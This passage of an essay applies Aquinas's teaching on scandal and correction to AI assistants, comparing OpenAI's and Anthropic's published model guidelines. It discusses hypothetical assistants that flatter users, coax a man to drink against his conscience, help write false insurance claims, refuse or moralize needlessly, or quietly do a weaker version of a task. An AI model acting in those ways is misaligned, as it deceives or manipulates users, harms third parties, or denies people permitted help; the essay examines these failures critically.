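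But an assistant that refused every request to hide something from a spouse would make some serious mistakes. A woman may ask how to stop her husband from reading her messages because she is planning his birthday party, or because he hits her and she is about to leave. In the second case, he has no right to know her plans. A refusal could put her in danger, and a remark about honesty in marriage would be cruel. The assistant can explain the privacy settings without asking her to justify herself, since hiding messages is not wrong in itself. It has much less reason to hesitate over her request than over the husband's, although both want to keep a secret from a spouse.

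### Something better than he asked for

In article 8 Aquinas quotes Augustine's advice on how to respond when someone asks for something he should not have. Augustine thinks we should give only what injures neither ourselves nor anyone else. Even when we refuse, we must be just to the person asking. If the request is unjust, we give him "something better than he asks" by reproving him.

On this view a reproof is a kind of gift, so a refusal should give the person something, which "I can't help with that" does not. The assistant could tell the husband that it won't help him lie to his wife, then offer to help him cancel the weekend or work out how to tell her the truth. Even if he wants neither, he has heard a reason for the refusal and can come back to the offer on Sunday night.

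A reproof of this kind is fraternal correction, the opposite of deliberate scandal, because it aims to remove a harm to a neighbour rather than cause one. In article 7, Aquinas adds that correction counts as a spiritual good only insofar as it can make the other person better. If the correction would scandalize that person, withholding it gives up no spiritual good. Aquinas applies a similar test to punishment, which is no longer just if it will clearly lead to more sins and worse ones.

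A person may therefore sometimes keep quiet about a wrong, but he may not say that it is fine, because that would be teaching error. An assistant can follow the same rule. If the husband comes back an hour later and asks how to reset his work password, the assistant need not bring up his marriage again. But if he asks whether an affair is really so bad when nobody finds out, it should not reassure him.

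Someone could object that correction is an act of love, and that a machine loves nobody. If the Vatican is right about machines, the assistant doesn't love its users, but the people who design it can still want those users to become better. They would be correcting people in general, like a radio preacher who doesn't know who is listening. A friend can do more, because he may know that the husband has already tried twice to end the affair, and he can phone him on Friday evening.

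### The cost of preaching and needless refusal

Many requests that sound bad are innocent. Suppose a thousand people ask an assistant whether two common medicines are dangerous together, and ten of them want to misuse the answer. Refusing everyone would fail the 990 others, who may need to know, while the ten can probably look it up. Adding a warning against misuse to every answer would treat the 990 as suspects. People who see warnings on harmless requests may also learn to ignore warnings that matter.

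In the experiments on quarrels, people liked an AI's criticism less than its approval, but the criticism left them more willing to apologize. The receptive tone that Isley and colleagues studied would probably make such criticism easier to take. But these people had raised the subject of their own conduct, so they could expect a judgment on it. Someone who asks only for a spreadsheet formula is likely to react worse to an unrequested comment on their honesty.

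What an assistant refuses also depends partly on which company made it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests in which two principles from a developer's rulebook conflicted. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized the principles differently and behaved differently. The study also found thousands of cases in which the written rules contradicted themselves or could be read in more than one way. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but even a more capable model must choose when two of its rules conflict.

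If one assistant refuses a user, he may therefore get what he wants from another. A bare refusal will often prevent nothing, which makes Augustine's "something better" more important. But the availability of other assistants doesn't justify writing the husband's alibi, any more than the existence of other dealers justifies selling drugs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's is *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and which Anthropic treats as the final authority on the subject.

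The table compares them on three points. The OpenAI column is based on *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) and passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Anthropic column is based on *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, which adapts the constitution's advice for human readers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
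|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Don't tell people what they seem to want to hear | Don't exploit emotions or use dishonest persuasion |
| Lecturing | Point out what the user may come to regret, but leave the decision to him | Avoid lecturing, moralizing and excessive warnings |
| Refusal | Keep firm limits only where people need protection; most other rules are defaults that users and developers can change | Don't refuse a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm, or do a weaker version of the task without explaining why |

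OpenAI's guidance on regret comes close to a mild form of correction. The passage Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants, which risks paternalism. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help him reflect, but it should not treat its guess about his later view as a decision he has already made. An assistant that followed this guidance would have served the man who planned to miss his sister's wedding much better than the one that called him brave.

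The guidance fits the alibi less well, because the husband may be sure that he won't regret his weekend. Other values have to cover his wife's interests. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A model could decline to write the alibi on those grounds. But if it only mentions possible regret and then writes the alibi, it repeats the mistake of the clerk who told a customer that her claim was fraud and wrote it for her anyway.

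OpenAI's strictest rules probably don't cover a husband's request for an alibi for an affair. The "red-line principles" in its *Model Spec* (2025) forbid using its models for "critical and high severity harms" such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz reports that these principles have not changed. He also complains that many of the examples in the new version are too easy because every consideration supports the same answer. The alibi would be a more instructive example, since respect for the husband's choices conflicts with fairness to his wife.

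The qualifying words in the Anthropic list matter a great deal. The advice is against refusing "reasonable" requests, adding "excessive" warnings and assuming bad intent "unnecessarily". It applies to the woman who wants to hide her messages but not to the husband, because he has announced the affair himself and the assistant would not need to assume bad intent. Read this way, the list is compatible with what Aquinas writes about correction that does no good. The advice against secretly doing a weaker version of a task also fits his rule about truth. An assistant that objects to the novelist's con man should tell her so, rather than hand her a dull speech as if it were its best work.

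More broadly, Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic as emphasizing character and virtue. Aquinas would probably find Anthropic's vocabulary more familiar, since he too starts from virtues such as affability and charity, but that doesn't show that Claude behaves better. OpenAI cut back its instruction to "love humanity" while removing what it called style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. Aquinas would agree, because he regards correction as an act of charity and would expect it to go wrong in someone who had learned only the right phrases.

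Both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short of their documents. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Spec. Such tests can help a company improve its assistant, and they also make it harder for its executives to claim they didn't know about its failures.

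## Which wrongs count when users do not share Catholic morals

OpenAI and Anthropic can test whether their models follow the written rules, but someone first has to decide which acts are wrong. The third premise, that the act a reply leads to is a sin, has been easy to accept so far because most of the examples involved cheating or cruelty. It is harder to accept when the Church condemns an act that both the user and the developer think is harmless.

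Hardly anyone defends insurance fraud, such as the woman's plan to claim for an undamaged television. The excuse that everyone pads a claim would be pointless if people saw nothing wrong with it. In another case, a married woman asks how she and her husband can put off having a third child, and the assistant recommends the pill. The Church condemns that too. The Pontifical Council for the Family's *Vademecum for Confessors Concerning Some Aspects of the Morality of Conjugal Life* (1997), a Vatican handbook for priests, calls contraception an "intrinsic evil" and the teaching against it "definitive and irreformable".

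The table shows the share of adults in five countries who called each act morally unacceptable. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), which covered 25 countries.

| Country | Using contraceptives | Drinking alcohol | A married person having an affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2% | 20% | 53% |
| Italy | 5% | 33% | 67% |
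| United States | 8% | 16% | 90% |
| Indonesia | 28% | 83% | 92% |
| Nigeria | 47% | 56% | 83% |

Many Catholics also disagree with the Church. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025), 84% of American Catholics wanted the Church to allow birth control. Some people are stricter than the Church. Catholic teaching permits moderate drinking, for example, but most Indonesians do not accept it.

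### Sin without guilt

Even if the Church is right that taking the pill for contraception is wrong, a woman who sincerely sees no harm in it may commit only a material sin, a wrong act without the guilt of a formal sin. In paragraph 1793 of the Catechism, the Holy See teaches that a person is not guilty of an evil done in "invincible" ignorance, meaning ignorance they are not responsible for, but that the act "remains no less an evil".

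Ignorance does not always excuse wrongdoing. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez describes a businessman who has cut corners on his taxes for years. Now and then it occurs to him that he should find out whether this is wrong, but he is always too busy. He could have learned the answer, so he is to blame for not knowing it.

Leading someone into a merely material sin can still be scandal, as when a flatterer convinces a man that he did nothing wrong. One of the Catholic Encyclopedia's examples is an adult who gets a child to utter blasphemies that the adult understands but the child may not. Otherwise, a person could avoid giving scandal by choosing victims who didn't know the act was wrong.

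### Applying the whole of Catholic teaching

A Catholic could say that the woman's opinion of the pill makes no difference. If contraception damages a marriage, as the Pontifical Council for the Family holds, it does so even when the couple has never heard of the teaching. Similarly, a plumber who knows that a pipe contains lead would not recommend it just because the householder thinks lead is safe. On this view, recommending the pill leads the woman into at least a material sin, so the third premise is true.

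However, the people at the company may not be guilty. If the developers sincerely see nothing wrong with the pill, and their ignorance is not their fault, any scandal they give is also only material. A Catholic executive who accepted the teaching and approved the recommendation anyway would not have this excuse, and neither would anyone at the company who let the assistant write false insurance claims, since they all know that fraud is wrong.

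By this standard, a great many doctors, pharmacists and health websites would also be giving scandal, though most of them have no reason of their own to accept the charge. That does not make the teaching false, but a Catholic would have to convince a company that contraception is wrong before he could convince it that it was giving scandal.

Even a company that accepted the teaching would not have to lecture every user. The Vatican's handbook advises priests to leave penitents in good faith if they are invincibly ignorant and would respond to correction by continuing as before, and so "begin formally to sin". The priest must still help them form their consciences, and if they ask, he may not approve a mistaken opinion. This gives an assistant a reason to keep quiet about the pill in some conversations, but not to recommend it.

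### Applying what everyone can know

Another possibility is to count only acts that people can recognize as wrong without accepting Catholicism. Catholics call this moral knowledge natural law. In *The Natural Law*, Aquinas starts from the principle that people should do good and avoid evil, then adds more specific aims that reason recognizes as good, such as preserving life, raising children, seeking the truth and living peaceably with others. He thinks everyone knows the most general principles, but that more specific rules have more exceptions and more people get them wrong. For example, we should return what someone has left in our care, but not if he wants it back to attack our country.

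This standard is attractive because a Catholic can put the charge to a Muslim or an atheist. Cheating an insurer is plainly a failure to live honestly with others. In *Upholding human dignity in AI*, Machidon (2024) argues for a universal standard of this sort, based on values such as human dignity, truthfulness and justice. He is answering Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, who thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify true ones. Machidon replies that agreement shifts with politics and fashion. He also cites a review of 200 documents on AI ethics and governance, only 6% of which mentioned children's rights.

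But this natural-law standard does not clearly exclude contraception from the wrongs that count. In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez quotes John Paul II, who held that the rule against contraception belongs to natural law as well as to revelation. A group of moral theologians in Kraków likewise wrote in *Les fondements de la doctrine de l’Eglise* that the Church opposes contraception on grounds of natural morality. If the standard covers every wrong that reason could in principle discover, the Church will say that it covers contraception.

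A standard that covers only what people actually know to be wrong may leave out too much. Aquinas repeats Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry, and explains that passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition can distort people's reason.

A defender could count only wrongs that follow from the general principles in a step or two. Fraud qualifies because nobody wants to be cheated. The case against the pill depends on a longer argument about the meaning of sex in marriage, and thoughtful people reject it at several points. This test gives a sensible answer for both women, but not for every request. For instance, it isn't obvious how many steps the argument against gambling takes, and the Pew Research Center found that 29% of Americans, 71% of Italians and 89% of Indonesians consider gambling morally unacceptable.

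### Applying the user's own conscience

A company could instead count as wrong whatever the user believes is wrong. Catholic teaching offers some support for this. The converts who joined the temple dinners in Corinth sinned because they thought the meal was idolatry, although Paul agreed that the meat was only meat. In Romans 14:23, he writes more generally that whatever is "not of faith" is sin. Aquinas interprets "not of faith" as contrary to conscience (*Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6).

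According to Aquinas, a person does wrong by choosing something he believes to be bad, even if there is nothing wrong with the act itself. A man convinced that he must not pick up a leaf would therefore do wrong by picking one up. Paragraph 1790 of the Catechism likewise teaches that a person must always obey the certain judgment of his conscience, and that if he deliberately acted against it, "he would condemn himself".

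An assistant could therefore scandalize a Muslim by coaxing him to drink. Suppose he is at dinner with clients and tells the assistant that he believes God forbids wine but feels awkward refusing it. The assistant replies that nobody will know and that he has earned a glass. The Church does not object to wine, but he would sin by drinking what he believes God forbids. The reply is wrong too, because paragraph 1789 of the Catechism requires respect for a neighbour's conscience. It quotes Paul's warning against wounding others' consciences and his advice not to do anything that makes a brother stumble.

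The assistant should go by what a user has told it, not by the user's religion. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) found that 83% of Muslims in Indonesia considered drinking morally unacceptable, compared with only 55% in Turkey. If a Turkish user asks which wine goes with lamb, the assistant has no reason to suspect that the user thinks drinking is wrong.

Coaxing the man to drink wine is different from arguing that he may. If a friend's reasons honestly convinced him that God permits wine, he could drink it without sinning. Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Questions Answered* (2023) explains that a mistaken conscience binds only conditionally, because anyone who can correct it should. But telling him "nobody will know" gives him no reason to think that wine is permitted. It encourages him to drink while he still believes it is wrong. He would deny that his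 belief is mistaken, and the assistant can decline to coax him without settling whether it is.

This standard works even when the developer and the user disagree. Suppose the married woman is a Catholic who thinks the pill is wrong, and the assistant tells her to stop fussing about old rules and take it. The assistant has encouraged her to commit a formal sin, even if its developer thinks the Church's teaching is absurd.

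But a clear conscience does not always make an act innocent. Aquinas gives the example of people who killed the Apostles believing they were serving God. He excuses a man who sleeps with another woman because he honestly mistook her for his wife, but not one who thinks God's law requires him to commit adultery, since he ought to know the law. Similarly, a user who sees nothing wrong with cheating an insurer may be to blame for his ignorance, and the insurer loses the money either way.

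Judging a company only by the user's conscience could also reward it for doing more harm. Paragraph 1792 of the Catechism lists "bad example given by others" among the sources of mistaken moral judgments. If an assistant reassured a user about fraud for a year until he no longer thought it wrong, this standard would clear the company because its assistant had corrupted his conscience.

A user's conscience can therefore add acts to the list of wrongs but can't remove any. Catholic teaching itself gives conscience this role. The false claim counts as a wrong whatever the woman believes, while the wine counts only for someone who believes it is wrong. The pill counts for the Catholic woman who shares the Church's view. For a woman who sees no harm in it, the third premise depends on whether the Church is right about contraception.

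### A morality "determined by a few"

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that aligning AI with human values is not enough unless people can openly discuss the ethical frameworks involved. Otherwise, he warns, the people in charge of AI will build their own moral views into it as an "invisible infrastructure". He adds that making AI more moral does not solve this "if that morality is determined by a few".

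This may seem to conflict with the demand that an AI not make evil look normal. In paragraph 122, Leo XIV praises art and culture for "resisting the normalization of evil". An assistant can do the same only if someone has decided what is evil, and in practice a small number of employees will have written the rules.

However, in paragraph 107 he objects to how those few people decide, not to their having moral standards. A company can publish its rules, explain them and change them when outsiders show that they are wrong. In paragraph 109, he also wants communities to be able to make choices and corrections themselves, instead of merely overseeing standards set by others. A Catholic school and a Muslim charity could then give the same model different instructions about contraception and alcohol, and tell their users so. But a firm that secretly trained its assistant to steer women away from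 the pill would be doing what he warns against in paragraph 107, even though it was promoting Church teaching.

Open discussion does not entirely remove the conflict, because people may agree to accept something the Church considers evil, as they probably would with contraception. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Harcourt asks whether people might reach a consensus on something "bad, or trivial", and whether pluralism about how to live might be good in itself. He is more hopeful about organizing AI so that no set of voices drowns out the others.

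Catholics have their own reasons not to treat agreement as proof. Machidon cites Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who valued democracy as a way to govern but denied that a majority can settle what is morally true. So a Catholic developer might accept that the public should debate an assistant's rules, lose the debate about the pill, and still believe that recommending it is wrong. Paragraph 1790 of the Catechism would then require him to follow his conscience, perhaps by asking to work on something else.

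### Whether guarding adults from temptation is paternalism

A liberal may object that adults do not need a company to protect them from temptation. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that a person's own good, physical or moral, does not justify forcing him to do anything. On this view, an assistant designed to protect users' souls treats adults like children, which is worse if they do not believe in the sin it is protecting them from. Harcourt notes that people outside the Church may distrust its moral opinions because of its teaching on abortion and homosexuality.

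The Catholic reply is that the doctrine of scandal restrains the tempter, not the person tempted. The Catholic Encyclopedia argues that if charity obliges us to help a neighbour in need, it obliges us even more strongly not to cause his sin. A host who avoids pressing a drink on a guest he knows has given up alcohol is not controlling the guest, who can still ask for one.

Grisez leaves people similar freedom in his account of admonition in *Living a Christian Life*. He suggests pointing out the apparent moral significance of what they are doing, without reproaching them for immorality. Liberals also have their own reasons to dislike flattery and coaxing, which can get people to act without thinking. Mill found it hard to decide whether a free society should tolerate people who profit from encouraging vice, such as the keepers of gambling houses.

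The reply is much weaker when the assistant withholds information. If it pretended the pill did not exist or exaggerated its risks, it would make the married woman's decision for her and also break Aquinas's rule against teaching error. A Catholic clinic that openly declines to prescribe the pill at least lets her know she must go elsewhere. Refusing to write the false insurance claim does not raise the problem of paternalism in the same way, because the refusal also protects the insurer.
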